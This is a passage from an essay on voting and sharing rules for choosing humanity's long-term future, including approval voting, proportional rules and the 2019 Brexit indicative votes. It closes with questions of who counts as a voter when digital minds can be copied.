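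Elections also tend to be repeated. Brams and Fishburn suggest a runoff if no candidate wins approval from a majority, and voters who regret their choice of president can choose another one later. A vote on the long-term future might cause lock-in, which would rule out both remedies. People could learn from trial ballots how much support each future has, but they would also learn when voting insincerely would help them.

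### Where to draw the line

In approval voting, each voter chooses their own approval cut-off, the level of satisfaction above which they mark an option as acceptable. In the running example, where voters set this cut-off determines the result.

| What each group approves | S | E | P | M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only its favourite | 55% | 30% | 15% | 0% |
| Anything better than the random-dictator lottery | 55% | 30% | 15% | 100% |
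| Anything it values above 0.55 | 55% | 30% | 70% | 70% |
| Anything better than its worst future | 100% | 30% | 70% | 100% |

S wins if each group approves only its favourite. M wins if each group approves everything it prefers to the lottery, because all three prefer M to it. P wins if the Settlers approve everything above 0.55 and the other two groups approve only their favourites, since P then gets 70% and nothing else gets more than 55%. The groups' preferences are the same in all three cases. In the third, the Preservers get their favourite with only 15% of the votes because they approve nothing else and the Settlers approve it too.

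An article by Weber, also called *Approval Voting*, suggests that people who know nothing about how others will vote should approve every option that is better than the average of those on offer. Here that elects M unanimously. Voters could instead compare each option with what happens if the vote fails. *Choosing by means of approval-preferential voting. The path-revised approval choice* (2014) interprets approval this way, as a preference for an option over a default. If the default is an untouched universe, S and M tie on 85%, because the Expanders prefer both to P. So the choice of baseline can change the result of an approval vote, just as it could completely change a bargain.

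Real voters would probably move their cut-offs when they learned who was likely to win. Brams and Fishburn report two estimates of the 1968 US presidential election under approval voting, based on a survey of how warmly people felt about each candidate. If people had approved everyone they found acceptable, Richard Nixon would have had 69.8%, Hubert Humphrey 60.8% and George Wallace 21.3%. If they had instead used their votes to decide between the two frontrunners, Nixon would have had 53.4% and Humphrey 46.6%, with Wallace unchanged. Nixon wins either way, but Humphrey looks much less widely acceptable in the second estimate.

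### Heitzig's potential stakeholders

Jobst Heitzig, who works on collective decision making, proposes using the same cut-off rule for everyone. In *Fair collective efficient altruism* he describes a procedure, which he calls highly speculative, for decisions such as whether to colonise space. The decision makers try to choose what the largest percentage of "potential stakeholders" would prefer to a random-dictator lottery. Potential stakeholders are all morally relevant beings who would exist in at least one possible future of at least one option.

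The procedure has two stages. In the first, the deciders work out the facts together. For each option, they list the futures it might lead to and estimate how likely each one is.

In the second stage, each decider gives every potential stakeholder a moral weight and tries to imagine what that being, with the same information, would want the deciders to have chosen. This produces a percentage for each option, and the average of an option's percentages is its chance in the lottery. Each decider then estimates what percentage of stakeholders would prefer each option to the lottery. The option with the highest average wins. Nobody runs the lottery, because Heitzig thinks it would be fair beforehand but could have very unequal results and would ignore compromises.

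The averages give more weight to precise and independent estimates. If a decider reports a standard deviation *S* for an estimate and a degree of independence *I* between 0 and 1, the estimate gets weight *I*/*S*². Suppose one decider thinks 80% of stakeholders would approve M, with a standard deviation of 5 points, and another thinks 40% would, with a standard deviation of 10. If both are fully independent, the first estimate counts four times as much as the second and the average is 72%. If the first decider borrowed most of her opinion from other people and puts her independence at 0.25, the two estimates count equally and the average is 60%.

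Deciders report these figures about themselves, which is a weakness. Someone who claims an error of 1 point counts 100 times as much as someone who claims an error of 10. The estimates also depend on each decider's moral weights, so a person who has always been sure that insects don't matter may well report a smaller error than a person who is torn.

Heitzig asks for so little information because the stakeholders might be very unlike humans. Measuring their wellbeing may be hopeless, and they may not have complete or consistent preferences. It is easier to imagine what such a being would do in our place than to judge how much more it would like one future than another. With ten options, a decider has to imagine, for each kind of being, one favourite and ten comparisons with the same lottery. Comparing every pair of options would take 45 comparisons.

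To judge whether a being would prefer M to a lottery, the deciders still need some idea of how strongly it feels about the possible outcomes, because the lottery offers a chance of something better and a chance of something worse. But a rough idea can be enough. If the deciders wrongly concluded that the Expanders would prefer the lottery, M would still win with 70% approval.

A more serious difficulty is that the options help to determine who votes. If E would create a million times as many beings as the other futures, and nearly all of those beings would want E chosen, the lottery is almost certain to pick E, and E gets nearly 100% approval. The deciders could prevent this by giving those beings much lower moral weights, but then the weights would determine the outcome and the voting would add little.

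### When a majority withdraws its approval

Suppose the groups fill in their own ballots and all plan to approve M. If the Settlers stop approving M, S wins by 55 to 45. The Settlers gain 0.1, while the Expanders lose 0.3 and the Preservers 0.4. The other groups can't prevent this with only 45% of the votes. Any majority that agrees on a favourite can secure it by approving nothing else.

Withholding approval is riskier for groups that need each other. In Weber's example, two groups each have 30% of the votes. Each rates its own candidate at 10, the other group's at 9 and a third candidate at 0, while the remaining 40% of voters want only the third candidate. If both groups approve only their favourites, the third candidate wins and both groups get 0, when approving each other's candidates would have given them at least 9. The first four US presidential elections used a variant of approval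 voting, and Nagel (2006), in *A Strategic Problem in Approval Voting*, traces the 1800 tie between Thomas Jefferson and Aaron Burr to strategy more than to miscalculation. In the method's favour, both men still finished ahead of every other candidate.

Approval voting compares well with single-candidate voting when Weber and Roger Myerson look for equilibria in Weber's example. In an equilibrium, everyone votes as well as they can given which races they expect to be close, and those expectations turn out to be right. When people can vote for only one candidate, there is an equilibrium in which the third candidate wins outright. Approval voting has no such equilibrium, although it has one in which all three candidates are roughly level.

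Heitzig's procedure would stop the Settlers from withdrawing their approval, since the deciders estimate preferences instead of collecting ballots. Deciders who were Settlers could still skew their estimates. The cut-off also protects M only because the Settlers dread E. If they valued both E and P at 0.9, the lottery would be worth 0.955 to them. They would no longer prefer M to it, and S would win with 55%. The minorities would then lose their protection because the majority disliked E and P less, which is a strange property for a safeguard.

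### Slight preferences and disasters

An approval counts the same whether the voter would be slightly disappointed or ruined if that future lost. Suppose there are only two futures, X and Y. For 51% of people, X is worth 1 and Y is worth 0.99. For the other 49%, X is a disaster worth 0 and Y is worth 1. Under Heitzig's cut-off, everyone approves only their favourite, because they prefer it to a lottery that might not deliver it. X therefore wins, which gives the majority only 0.01 more than Y would and leaves the other 49% with a disaster.

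Heitzig proposes a variant for deciders who trust their estimates more. It replaces each approval with a score that is 1 for a stakeholder's favourite, 0 for an option exactly as good as the lottery, and negative for anything worse. In the running example, M scores 0.51 and S scores 0.43, so even on a ballot where M is slightly less popular, the Settlers' large share of the votes no longer guarantees them S. But X still beats Y, with scores of about 0.04 and −0.04. The variant measures each person's gains and losses on their own scale, so with two options the scores don't show how little the majority has at stake.

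Weber argues that no single election can solve this problem if everybody votes in their own interest, since a person with a slight preference has no reason to hold back. People could reveal how much they care if they had a limited number of votes to use over a series of elections, or if they had to give something up to vote. The first method wouldn't work for a single vote on the whole future, because there would be no later elections to save votes for.

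Using the random-dictator lottery as the cut-off also helps Thomas Cederborg's fanatics, the 1% whose favourite punishment makes the lottery worth −0.01 to everyone else. Suppose the options are the majority's favourite future, the punishment, and a universe that the fanatics own but in which they hurt nobody. The majority approves the first and the third, since even a universe worth 0 to it is better than the lottery. The fanatics approve the second and the third. The fanatics' harmless universe therefore beats the majority's favourite by 100% to 99%. Approval voting thus gives the fanatics the whole universe, whereas maximising the Nash product gave them a 3% chance of owning it.

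### Who writes the options

Adding a better compromise to that list would not necessarily help. A future that gave the fanatics 3% of the universe and the majority the rest might also get 100% approval, and the vote would then need a rule for breaking the tie.

Whoever writes the list of options can exploit the same gap. If the Settlers write it, they can leave out M and offer the deal that suited them better in the parliament, an 80% chance of M and a 20% chance of S. Everyone still prefers this to the lottery, so it wins unanimously, but most of the loss compared with M falls on the Expanders and Preservers. If the Settlers offer no compromise, S wins.

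Even options that nobody wants can affect the result. Suppose people approve whatever is better than average, and someone adds six futures that are worth 0 to every group. The average falls so far that the Expanders and Preservers now approve S, whose approval rises from 55% to 100%, tying with M. These additions don't change Heitzig's cut-off, because the lottery includes only futures that are somebody's favourite. Adding a future that is somebody's favourite but terrible for everyone else does change it, as in the example of the fanatics.

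### The House of Commons in 2019

The British parliament tried something close to approval voting during its dispute over how to leave the European Union. After rejecting the government's withdrawal agreement, members of parliament voted for or against each of several alternatives on 27 March and 1 April 2019. UK Parliament's *What's next for Brexit?* (2019) reports the first round, and *House of Commons holds second round of indicative votes* (2019) reports the second.

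| Option | 27 March, for–against | 1 April, for–against |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmatory public vote | 268–295 | 280–292 |
| Customs union | 264–272 | 273–276 |
| Labour's alternative plan | 237–307 | |
| Common Market 2.0 | 188–283 | 261–282 |
| Revocation to avoid no deal | 184–293 | |
| No deal | 160–400 | |
| Contingent preferential arrangements | 139–422 | |
| EFTA and EEA | 65–377 | |
| Parliamentary supremacy | | 191–292 |

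No option won more support than opposition. Under Brams and Fishburn's rule, the public vote would still have won both rounds, because it had the most votes in favour. Subtracting the votes against would have made the customs union the winner both times, with net scores of −8 and −3. The Commons got no result because it was looking for a majority, which approval voting doesn't need. A majority threshold for whole futures would block unpopular winners, but it would also favour whatever happens by default.

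Klemperer, a research fellow at the Constitution Society, blames the failure largely on MPs who refused to approve compromises in the hope that only their own favourite would succeed. ConservativeHome (2019) gives this some support, noting that some supporters of Common Market 2.0 and of a second referendum had voted against each other's proposals and against a customs union. But a vote against a compromise isn't always tactical. The MP Layla Moran said she could not treat compromises as equal to the outcomes she thought were truly in the national interest, and wished she could rank the options. That sounds more like discomfort with a yes-or-no ballot than an attempt to manipulate it.

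The choice of options mattered too. The Speaker selected eight of the 16 motions that MPs had submitted for the first round, and the government's deal was not among the eight. Sayer (2019), in *What They Don't Want*, counts 34 MPs who voted against all eight, 32 of them Conservatives. He suggests that they either held the whole question in contempt or wanted the deal and had no way to vote for it, two positions that produce the same ballot.

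MPs may have been closer to a compromise than the vote totals suggest. List and Spiekermann, of the London School of Economics, found that they could place 511 of the 602 MPs who voted in the first round on a single scale, with the supporters of each option next to one another. The group in the middle supported Common Market 2.0, the customs union and Labour's plan. They caution that party orders and tactics may have affected the votes, so the scale might not reflect MPs' preferences.

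These votes are better evidence about ballots and agendas than about how people would behave when the whole future is at stake. They were not binding, and the organisers meant the first round to produce a shortlist, so MPs lost little by holding out. Parties told some of their members how to vote, and the cabinet abstained. No faction of MPs had a majority for its favourite option, whereas the Settlers do and so could withhold approval from M without risking deadlock.

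Klemperer would replace approvals with majority judgment, in which voters grade each option from "excellent" to "unacceptable" and the best median grade wins. This would have let Moran express her preferences, but M would still lose. If the Settlers honestly graded S as excellent and M as good, more than half of the grades for S would be excellent, and S would win without any tactical voting.

### Preference and consent

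Brams and Fishburn could reply that S deserves to win because it beats each of the other futures in a head-to-head vote, which is the standard they use to judge voting methods. By that standard, the Settlers' tactics would restore the right result, and anyone who thinks M should win would need a different standard.

Prasad (2019), in *Rational group decision-making*, argues that majority rule should depend on what people consent to, not on what they prefer. Suppose two of three friends prefer pepperoni pizza to cheese but would eat either, and the third will eat only cheese. A majority prefers pepperoni, but all three consent to cheese. He also cites polls of US Republican voters from March and April 2016, when the party's presidential nomination was almost decided. Donald Trump came first when pollsters asked for people's top choice, but last or tied for last when they asked which candidates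 people were willing to support.

People seem willing to approve several options when a pollster asks. In a 1976 survey that Brams and Fishburn describe, 225 Pennsylvania voters saw lists of presidential candidates, and 72% of those who voted supported two, three or four of them. But respondents in both the survey and the polls had little to gain by withholding support.

Prasad also claims that approval voting isn't affected by irrelevant options. If a group chooses chocolate ice cream over vanilla, hearing that there is strawberry too shouldn't make it switch to vanilla. A commenter on *Improving group decision making* objects that results like this assume the ballots fully express people's preferences. For example, adding the six worthless futures changed what people approved, even though it didn't change how they ranked the original four.

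Consent might give people a firmer cut-off, because someone who won't eat pepperoni will still refuse it when the other options get worse. But that person can go without pizza, whereas a Preserver who refuses to consent to S will still have to live in it if the Settlers win. What the Preserver will accept therefore depends on what would happen otherwise.

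## Approval ballots that share out the result

In an ordinary approval vote, an option with 45% support can get nothing while one with 55% gets everything. The same ballots could instead determine each option's share of galaxies, money, broadcasting time or the probability of winning a lottery. Aziz, Bogomolnaia and Moulin study such rules in *Fair mixing* (2017). They assume that each voter either likes or dislikes each option, and that a voter's satisfaction is the total share that goes to options they like. For example, a club member who can attend only on Tuesdays and Fridays cares only about how many of the club's meetings fall on those days.

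### Four sharing rules

Suppose the Settlers approve only S, the Expanders approve E and M, and the Preservers approve P and M. S then has 55% approval, M has 45%, E has 30% and P has 15%.

- The *utilitarian rule* gives everything to the option with the most approvals, as ordinary approval voting does. S gets 100%.
- Under the *conditional utilitarian rule*, each voter controls an equal share and gives it to whichever of their approved options has the most approvals overall. The Settlers' 55% goes to S. The Expanders and Preservers both give their shares to M, which gets 45%.
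- The *random priority rule* puts the voters in a random order. The first voter strikes out every option they dislike. Each later voter does the same with what remains, unless that would leave nothing, in which case the rule skips them. S survives if a Settler comes first, and M survives otherwise, so their chances are 55% and 45%.
- The *Nash product rule* chooses the shares that maximise the product of all the voters' satisfactions. This also gives 55% to S and 45% to M.

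Without M, the last three rules would give 30% to E and 15% to P. When the Expanders and Preservers agree on M, 45% of the result takes a form that both groups accept, and the Settlers still get their 55%.

The three rules don't always agree. This example, adapted from *Fair mixing*, has five voters and four options.

| Voter | Approves |
|---|---|
| 1 | C, D |
| 2 | D |
| 3 | A, B |
| 4 | A, C |
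| 5 | B, D |

| Rule | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Conditional utilitarian | 20% | 10% | 10% | 60% |
| Random priority | 20% | 16.7% | 16.7% | 46.7% |
| Nash product | 40% | 0% | 0% | 60% |

The conditional utilitarian rule wastes some possible satisfaction here, and random priority wastes even more. Under the conditional utilitarian rule, moving B's 10% to A and C's 10% to D would raise voter 2's satisfaction from 60% to 70% without changing anyone else's.

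### What each rule guarantees

A minimal standard of fairness is that, for each of *n* voters, at least 1/*n* of the result goes to options that voter approves. A stronger standard applies to groups, so if 15% of voters hand in identical ballots, at least 15% of the result must go to options they approve. A division is Pareto efficient if no other division would make some voter better off without making another worse off. A rule is strategyproof if no single voter can gain by misreporting what they like.

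| Rule | Fair shares | Efficient | Strategyproof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | No | Yes | Yes |
| Conditional utilitarian | Yes | No | Yes |
| Random priority | Yes | No | Yes |
| Nash product | Yes | Yes | No |

The Nash product rule also protects groups whose members all approve some common option, even if their ballots differ. Such a group's average satisfaction must be at least its share of the electorate. Voters 3 and 4 both approve A and make up 40% of the five voters, so their average satisfaction should be at least 40%. The Nash rule gives them exactly 40%, but the conditional utilitarian rule gives them 30%. Under the Nash rule, no group could do better by taking its proportional share of the decision and using it alone, which would matter to groups thinking of leaving.

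### Why no rule has all three properties

Every row of that table has a "No" in it. According to *Fair mixing*, Bogomolnaia, Moulin and Stong proved in 2005 that no rule which treats voters alike and options alike can be efficient, strategyproof and fair to individuals. In 2021, Florian Brandl and colleagues proved a stronger version, in which fairness requires only that every voter gets something above zero. Aziz, Lederer and Vollen (2026) restate it in *Approximate Strategyproofness in Approval-based Budget Division*. Brandt writes in *Distribution Rules under Dichotomous Preferences* that the conflict starts at four options and six voters.

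The five voters above are one short of that number, but they show where the conflict comes from. Suppose voter 1 hides her approval of D and claims to like only C. The Nash rule can no longer leave C with nothing, because voter 1 would then seem to get nothing. It now gives a third each to C and D and a sixth each to A and B. Voter 1's satisfaction rises from 60% to 66.7%, because she actually likes both C and D, and voters 2 and 5 still secure a share for D.

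Under the conditional utilitarian rule, the same lie lowers voter 1's satisfaction from 70% to 60%. Voter 5 gave her whole share to D because it was the most popular option. Without voter 1's approval, D is only as popular as B, so voter 5 splits her share between them. Under this rule, hiding your approval of an option can only move other voters' shares away from it.

This protection works because each voter's share follows a fixed instruction. But the instruction ignores how options fit together, so the rule keeps B and C even though A and D could replace them. To make that replacement, a rule would have to respond to the whole pattern of ballots, which voters could then distort. A full proof has to show that no rule, however sophisticated, avoids this problem.

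The waste could be large. *Fair mixing* constructs cases in which another division would multiply everyone's satisfaction by about a third of the cube root of the number of voters, or about 670 times with 8 billion voters. These are artificial worst cases, but the conditional utilitarian rule wastes nothing when there are at most four voters or three options, or when the options can be lined up so that each voter approves an unbroken stretch of them. The running example meets this last condition in the order S, E, M, P. Three value-groups that each filled in one weighted ballot could therefore have all three guarantees, provided they really saw only two levels of quality.

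It may also be enough to reduce how much voters can gain by lying. Aziz, Lederer and Vollen measure how much a voter can multiply their satisfaction by lying on their ballot. Under the Nash rule, lying can at most double it, and no rule with the same guarantee of average satisfaction has a lower limit. Under three other rules they study, the largest possible increase grows with the number of voters or options. In their simulations of the Nash rule, at least one voter could gain by lying in almost every case, but the gain was always small.

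The limit of 2 applies to one person lying alone, but a delegate who misreports for a value-group does so on behalf of the whole group. *Fair mixing* notes that no efficient rule can always prevent groups from gaining by lying.

Exclusion is another possible remedy. The *egalitarian rule* makes the least satisfied voter's share as large as possible, then the next voter's, and so on. It is efficient, and voters gain nothing by lying if the organisers can keep people out of whatever they claimed to dislike, as a club can with its meetings. A designer could bar Settlers who rejected M from living in it, but this would not punish a Settler who was simply glad that M existed somewhere. The rule also takes no account of how many voters are on each side, so S and M in the example would get equal shares even if the Settlers were 99% of the population.

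### When a compromise is almost good enough

All these results assume that voters are equally happy with everything they approve. The Settlers value M at 0.9 and S at 1, so they have to decide whether 0.9 counts as approval. Suppose the shares are probabilities and the other two groups approve M as before. The conditional utilitarian, random priority and Nash rules all give these results:

| Settlers approve | Outcome | Settlers | Expanders | Preservers |
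|---|---|---|---|---|
| S only | 55% S, 45% M | 0.955 | 0.335 | 0.38 |
| S and M | M for certain | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.60 |

The Settlers gain 0.055 by hiding their approval of M, even under the two rules that are supposed to be strategyproof. The theorem still holds because it is about voters for whom M would be worth 1, and those voters would have no reason to hide their approval.

The Expanders would then do better by hiding their approval too, and all three groups would be back at the random-dictator lottery, as they were in the parliament without binding promises.

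Letting voters give ratings instead of approvals helps only a little. Heitzig and Simmons (2020) call this version of the Nash rule the Nash Lottery in *Efficient democratic decisions via nondeterministic proportional consensus*. If all three groups report their true utilities, M is certain to win. If the Settlers pretend that M is worth only 0.5 to them, S has a 43% chance of winning and M has 57%, and this lottery is worth about 0.94 to them.

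### Approval on condition

The Settlers can safely hide their approval because the others keep supporting M without them. *Some chance for consensus* (Heitzig and Simmons, 2010) proposes a ballot that makes hiding approval risky. Each voter names a "consensus" option and a fallback. If everyone names the same consensus option, it wins. Otherwise the organisers draw one ballot at random and carry out its fallback.

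Suppose all three groups name M as the consensus and their own favourite as the fallback. If any group withdraws, everyone gets the random-dictator lottery instead. The Settlers' result would then fall from 0.90 to 0.64, the Expanders' from 0.50 to 0.41, and the Preservers' from 0.60 to 0.26. No group gains by withdrawing, so the ballot works like a binding promise that takes effect only if everyone signs.

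The fallback has to be a lottery for this to work. Heitzig and Simmons point out that if the fallback were a majority vote or the status quo, whoever preferred that result could hold out for it. The ballot also doesn't force anyone to settle on M. If two groups name something else, the third can't change the result by naming M, so people need some way to find the compromise before they vote.

In a second version, voters also submit ratings. The organisers draw a ballot, and its proposed consensus wins if every voter rates that proposal at least as highly as the fallback lottery. Voters then don't all have to propose the same thing, but they all still have to find the winning proposal acceptable.

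### One obstinate voter

Requiring unanimity among 8 billion people is hopeless. One person who misunderstands the ballot or refuses all compromise would replace a guaranteed M with the lottery. A reasonable person could also do this. A Settler who valued M at only 0.6, but otherwise agreed with the group, would prefer the lottery, which is worth 0.64 to them.

Heitzig and Simmons's later method, Maximal Partial Consensus (MaxParC), allows for some refusals. Each voter gives every option a number from 0 to 100. A 10 for M means "I will approve M if fewer than 10% of voters don't." To work out who approves M, the organisers can start by assuming that everybody does, remove the voters whose condition fails, and repeat until nobody else drops out. They then draw a ballot at random, and of the options that voter approves, the one with the most approvals overall wins.

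If every voter gives their own favourite 100 and M 10, M is certain to win. If 1% of voters refuse and give M a 0, the other 99% still approve it. M then has a 99% chance of winning, and the objectors now control only their own 1% share, which goes to their favourites.

If all the Preservers refuse to approve M, the other voters drop it too, because 15% is more refusal than they will accept, and the Preservers' result falls to 0.26. But if the others had given M a 20, it would keep an 85% chance and the Preservers would get 0.66, more than the 0.60 they would get by cooperating. Lower numbers discourage people from holding out but give everyone else less protection from those who do so anyway. Even at 10, Preservers making up 9% of the electorate could refuse without destroying the agreement, which would raise the Preservers' result to 0.636.

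MaxParC also protects people who deserve no protection. Cederborg's fanatics could refuse every compromise and keep their 1% chance of punishing everyone else.

Heitzig and Simmons compared these methods with ordinary voting in more than 2.5 million simulated decisions, with a mixture of honest, lazy and strategic voters. They scaled each voter's satisfaction from 0% for their least preferred option to 100% for their favourite.

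| Method | Average satisfaction |
|---|---|
| Single-choice, approval, rating and instant-runoff voting | About 67% |
| A simple Condorcet method, Nash Lottery and MaxParC | About 61% |
| Random ballot and the two earlier consensus methods | About 57% |

Under MaxParC, the most likely option had about a 65% chance of winning on average, so the result still depended considerably on luck. A majority of the simulated voters usually preferred the results of majority methods, and real people seem to have similar preferences. In an experiment with money at stake, which Heitzig and co-authors published in 2024, a sizable fraction of participants chose a method with an element of chance over single-choice voting, but those in the majority strongly preferred majority methods. This preference is a problem for anyone who needs the Settlers' consent to introduce MaxParC.

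Heitzig and Simmons don't recommend these methods for a single enormous decision. They say few people would flip a coin to decide which of two newlyweds should be the household's dictator. They think chance is fairer when a couple uses it for many small decisions, because the luck evens out. This is a reason not to choose a whole future by lottery, unless someone can split that choice into many smaller ones.

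### Proportionality over many decisions

With enough decisions, the organisers don't need a lottery. They can keep track of who has won before and give other groups their turn, which researchers call perpetual voting. Under approval voting, a fixed bloc of 51% can win every decision. Chandak, Goel and Peters (2024) address this problem in *Proportional Aggregation of Preferences for Sequential Decision Making*. They want a group with 20% of the voters, whose members always approve some common option, to win about 20% of the decisions. If the members approve a common option only half the time, the guarantee falls to 10%.

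They study three rules. Suppose 100 voters decide how to use 20 regions of space, one after another, and fill in the same ballots as before each time.

Under the *Method of Equal Shares*, each voter starts with a budget of 1, and each decision costs 100/20 = 5. Each decision goes to the option whose supporters can split the cost for the least per person. The 55 Settlers pay 1/11 each whenever S wins, so they can afford 11 decisions. The 45 Expanders and Preservers pay 1/9 each whenever M wins, so they can afford 9. S therefore wins the first 11 regions and M wins the last 9.

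*Sequential Phragmén*, which adapts a nineteenth-century Swedish proposal, adds a total burden of 1 with each decision, spread among the winning option's supporters. The next winner is the option that would leave its supporters with the lightest burdens. Here the method alternates between S and M for most of the sequence and also ends with 11 and 9. The order would matter if the nearest regions were the best ones, or if someone stopped the process halfway.

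*Proportional Approval Voting* chooses all 20 results together. Each voter contributes 1 point for the first result they approve, 1/2 for the second, 1/3 for the third and so on, and the rule picks the set of results with the highest total. Because each further win adds fewer points, the total is again highest with 11 regions for S and 9 for M.

This last rule gives the strongest guarantees, but it requires every ballot on every decision in advance. Equal Shares requires only the number of decisions in advance, and Phragmén's rule requires no information about future decisions. Chandak and colleagues, in a revision of March 2025, report a recent proof by Edith Elkind and co-authors that no rule can match the strongest guarantee if the ballots arrive one decision at a time. People settling space over billions of years would not know the number of decisions in advance, let alone the ballots.

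Chandak and colleagues tested the rules on anonymised ballots from the 2020 and 2022 general elections in 15 counties in California and Colorado. In 41 voting districts of Shasta County, California, for instance, each set of ballots covered an average of 32 contests and 1,682 voters. The method these elections use is equivalent to approval voting in each contest. Proportional Approval Voting would have made satisfaction more equal and raised it for the voter a quarter of the way up from the least satisfied, with almost no loss in average satisfaction. But people cast those votes under the existing rules and might have voted differently under new ones.

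Another experiment used the Moral Machine, a website that asked millions of people whom a self-driving car should hit. The researchers trained a separate model on responses from each of 197 countries and had the models vote on 100 decisions. They also trained one combined model on an equal number of responses from every country. The combined model made the same choice as approval voting in 84% of the decisions, and proportional rules satisfied the countries more equally. So training a single model on everyone's answers did not blend their views in proportion, even with balanced data. The researchers chose options that the country models disagreed about because the models voted much alike on randomly chosen ones. The difference would therefore be smaller in typical cases.

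Chandak and colleagues suggest that such rules could replace the bargaining in a moral parliament, which is hard to specify. Delegates would no longer need to negotiate, but they would still have an incentive to mislead. No proportional rule in this setting is strategyproof, and whoever sets the order of the decisions can influence the results. The rules also count all decisions equally. In a parliament, the Preservers can give up ten small matters to win a large one, but these rules would score ten small wins above the large one they wanted.

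### What can be divided

Distant galaxies suit these rules best, since 45% of them is a meaningful quantity and one group can use its share without interfering with another's. Even here, the ballots don't record how much each group needs. The rules would give the Settlers 55% of everything, although a group with saturating preferences might be content with 1%. *Fair mixing* also acknowledges that its model rules out cases where options are worth more in combination. Because satisfaction in the model is proportional to the share, it can't represent a share that is useless below a certain size, as half a wilderness might be to the Preservers.

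Taking turns works for a television channel, but some uses of space can't be undone. The Preservers want a galaxy to stay untouched, so they lose whether the Expanders' turn comes first or second.

Other choices apply to everyone at once. If 10% of voters approve an experiment that might destroy all life, giving them a tenth of the galaxies to run it in doesn't protect the other nine tenths. Similarly, people who want a ban on creating suffering minds want it everywhere, and applying it to 85% of space wouldn't help the victims in the other 15%. Designers could include such questions in a long series of decisions and let the losing side win something else, but a proportional rule would then count winning a vote on naming stars as fair compensation for losing the vote on torture.

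## Membership, enforcement and revision

Every calculation so far has assumed a fixed list of voters who all respect the result. Somebody has to decide whom to count before percentages like 55, 30 and 15 mean anything. The groups also need a reason to keep the deal after one of them becomes strong enough to break it, and a way to change it if it turns out to be a mistake.

### Splitting groups and copying voters

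Giving each value-group one vote rewards groups that split, just as equal shares per group did. Giving each person one vote avoids this, but it fails if minds can run on computers. Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, consider AIs and emulated brains that might be conscious and have interests. Anyone with enough hardware could copy such a mind quickly, so digital minds might vastly outnumber humans within a fraction of a human lifetime. Ordinary democratic principles would then give the digital majority control of the government, including its property laws.

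The table shows how splitting and copying affect the running example, assuming a population of 8 billion. The last column gives the deal with the highest vote-weighted Nash product, using a random-dictator lottery as the baseline.

| Who votes | Settlers | Expanders | Preservers | Resulting deal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each person | 55% | 30% | 15% | M |
| Each mind, after Expanders make 8 billion copies of themselves | 27.5% | 65% | 7.5% | 43% M, 57% E |
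| Each group | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% | M |
| Each group, after the Preservers split in two | 25% | 25% | 50% | 80% M, 20% P |

After the copying, the lottery is worth 0.705 to the Expanders, so they turn down M, which is worth only 0.5. The new deal gives them about 0.79, while the Settlers fall from 0.9 to 0.39 and the Preservers from 0.6 to 0.26. In a majority vote, slightly more than 3.2 billion copies would win them E outright. A single rich Expander could pay for all the copies, so one vote per mind could soon hand victory to whoever owns the most computers.

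Shulman and Bostrom suggest that people who copy themselves might have to share their vote with the copies, which would bring back the first row of the table. They ask whether we would accept the same rule for humans. If people could make a baby every few minutes by pouring garden waste into a machine, society would probably limit how many they made, perhaps by requiring permits or a deposit for each child's upbringing. So a similar limit on digital minds would not necessarily be prejudice against machines.

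Vote sharing works well as long as the copies agree. After a thousand years apart, they may want quite different things, yet each would still have only a tiny fraction of a vote because it began as a copy. It is also unclear what to do about a company that designs new minds from scratch, since the company has no personal vote to share with them.

Bostrom and Shulman (2023) argue in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society* that once people can mass-produce minds that reliably support any cause, society must either change one-person-one-vote or regulate the production of minds. Regulation seems the better option because it doesn't create a huge class of people with almost no votes. But somebody would have to monitor every computer big enough to hold a mind.

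*Comment on “Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society”* finds the list too conservative and too anthropomorphic, and doubts that the concepts behind human rights declarations will survive very advanced AI. Persons are harder to count if they can merge, copy and edit themselves. One way to avoid counting them is to fix each group's share on a set date and let the group support as many copies as it likes from its own resources. The Expanders would then not increase their share by copying themselves, but nobody created after that date would have a claim of their own.

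### People who aren't there to vote

Baum called the question of whose views count "standing". Future people are the largest group whose standing is in doubt. Some philosophers hold that we have duties only to people who already exist, but Shulman and Bostrom note that a strict version would give us no moral reason to limit climate change for the sake of later generations. Giving future people votes can instead give them too much influence. In Heitzig's procedure, the votes of an enormous future population can practically ensure that the future in which they exist is chosen.

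A reserved share would protect future people without requiring anyone to guess how they would vote. Bostrom and Shulman tentatively suggest several minimum shares for humanity, though not specifically for future people. One would give everybody at least a quadrillionth of the accessible universe, which is about 400,000 stars per person, given 4 billion galaxies in reach and perhaps 100 billion stars in each. Shares of that size for all 8 billion living people would total only 0.0008% of the accessible universe. A more ambitious minimum would give present-day humanity control of about 10%.

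They also think past generations should get some consideration, since carrying out the wishes of the dead arguably still benefits them. They suggest giving the dead more than 1% of humanity's allocation, and consider it possible that the dead should count equally with the living. Roughly 100 billion people have died, so equal treatment would leave the living with about 7% of humanity's share.

Animals are harder to fit into any kind of vote. Forethought puts the number of land animals slaughtered in factory farms at over 70 billion by 2025, so under one vote per mind, farm animals would easily outvote humans. But nobody knows which of the four futures a chicken would choose. Forethought points out that many oppressed groups won better treatment partly through protests and strikes, which chickens can't organize. People could also design digital minds that never complain. A parliament that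 admits only those who demand a seat would exclude both animals and these digital minds.

Rules about how to treat such beings may therefore protect them better than votes do. Bostrom and Shulman say that we should also help nonhuman animals, and that we should try not to create a mind that is likely to be miserable, even if it would approve of being created. The second principle would have stopped Bob's advocate from creating OldSteve, whose consent was the loophole in ELYSIUM's rules.

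Some AI systems might deserve votes, but probably not all of them. Shulman and Bostrom observe that methods that give every set of preferences an equal say could count a digital thermostat as much as a psychologically complex mind. AI systems could also have very large claims on resources without any votes. If the energy that keeps one person alive for a month could run ten digital minds for a year, it would sustain 120 times as much life. A reply, *Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)*, criticizes their paper for not distinguishing between a single mind that benefits more than any human and a large number of minds that do so collectively. The distinction matters here because one vote per mind would give the large population enormous power and the single mind hardly any.

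Designers could put off part of this decision. Bostrom and Shulman suggest storing copies of early AI systems, so that a safer and better-informed society can compensate them later if it decides they were owed something. The stored systems would still depend on the original members' generosity.

### Machines that keep promises

Ordinary contracts rely on courts and police, which may not last a century, let alone a billion years. *Convergence and Compromise* hopes that superintelligence will make "iron-clad contracts" possible. Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025) describes how a dominant power could use AI to enforce a constitution indefinitely:

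1. Train an AI to understand the constitution and to have its enforcement as a goal.
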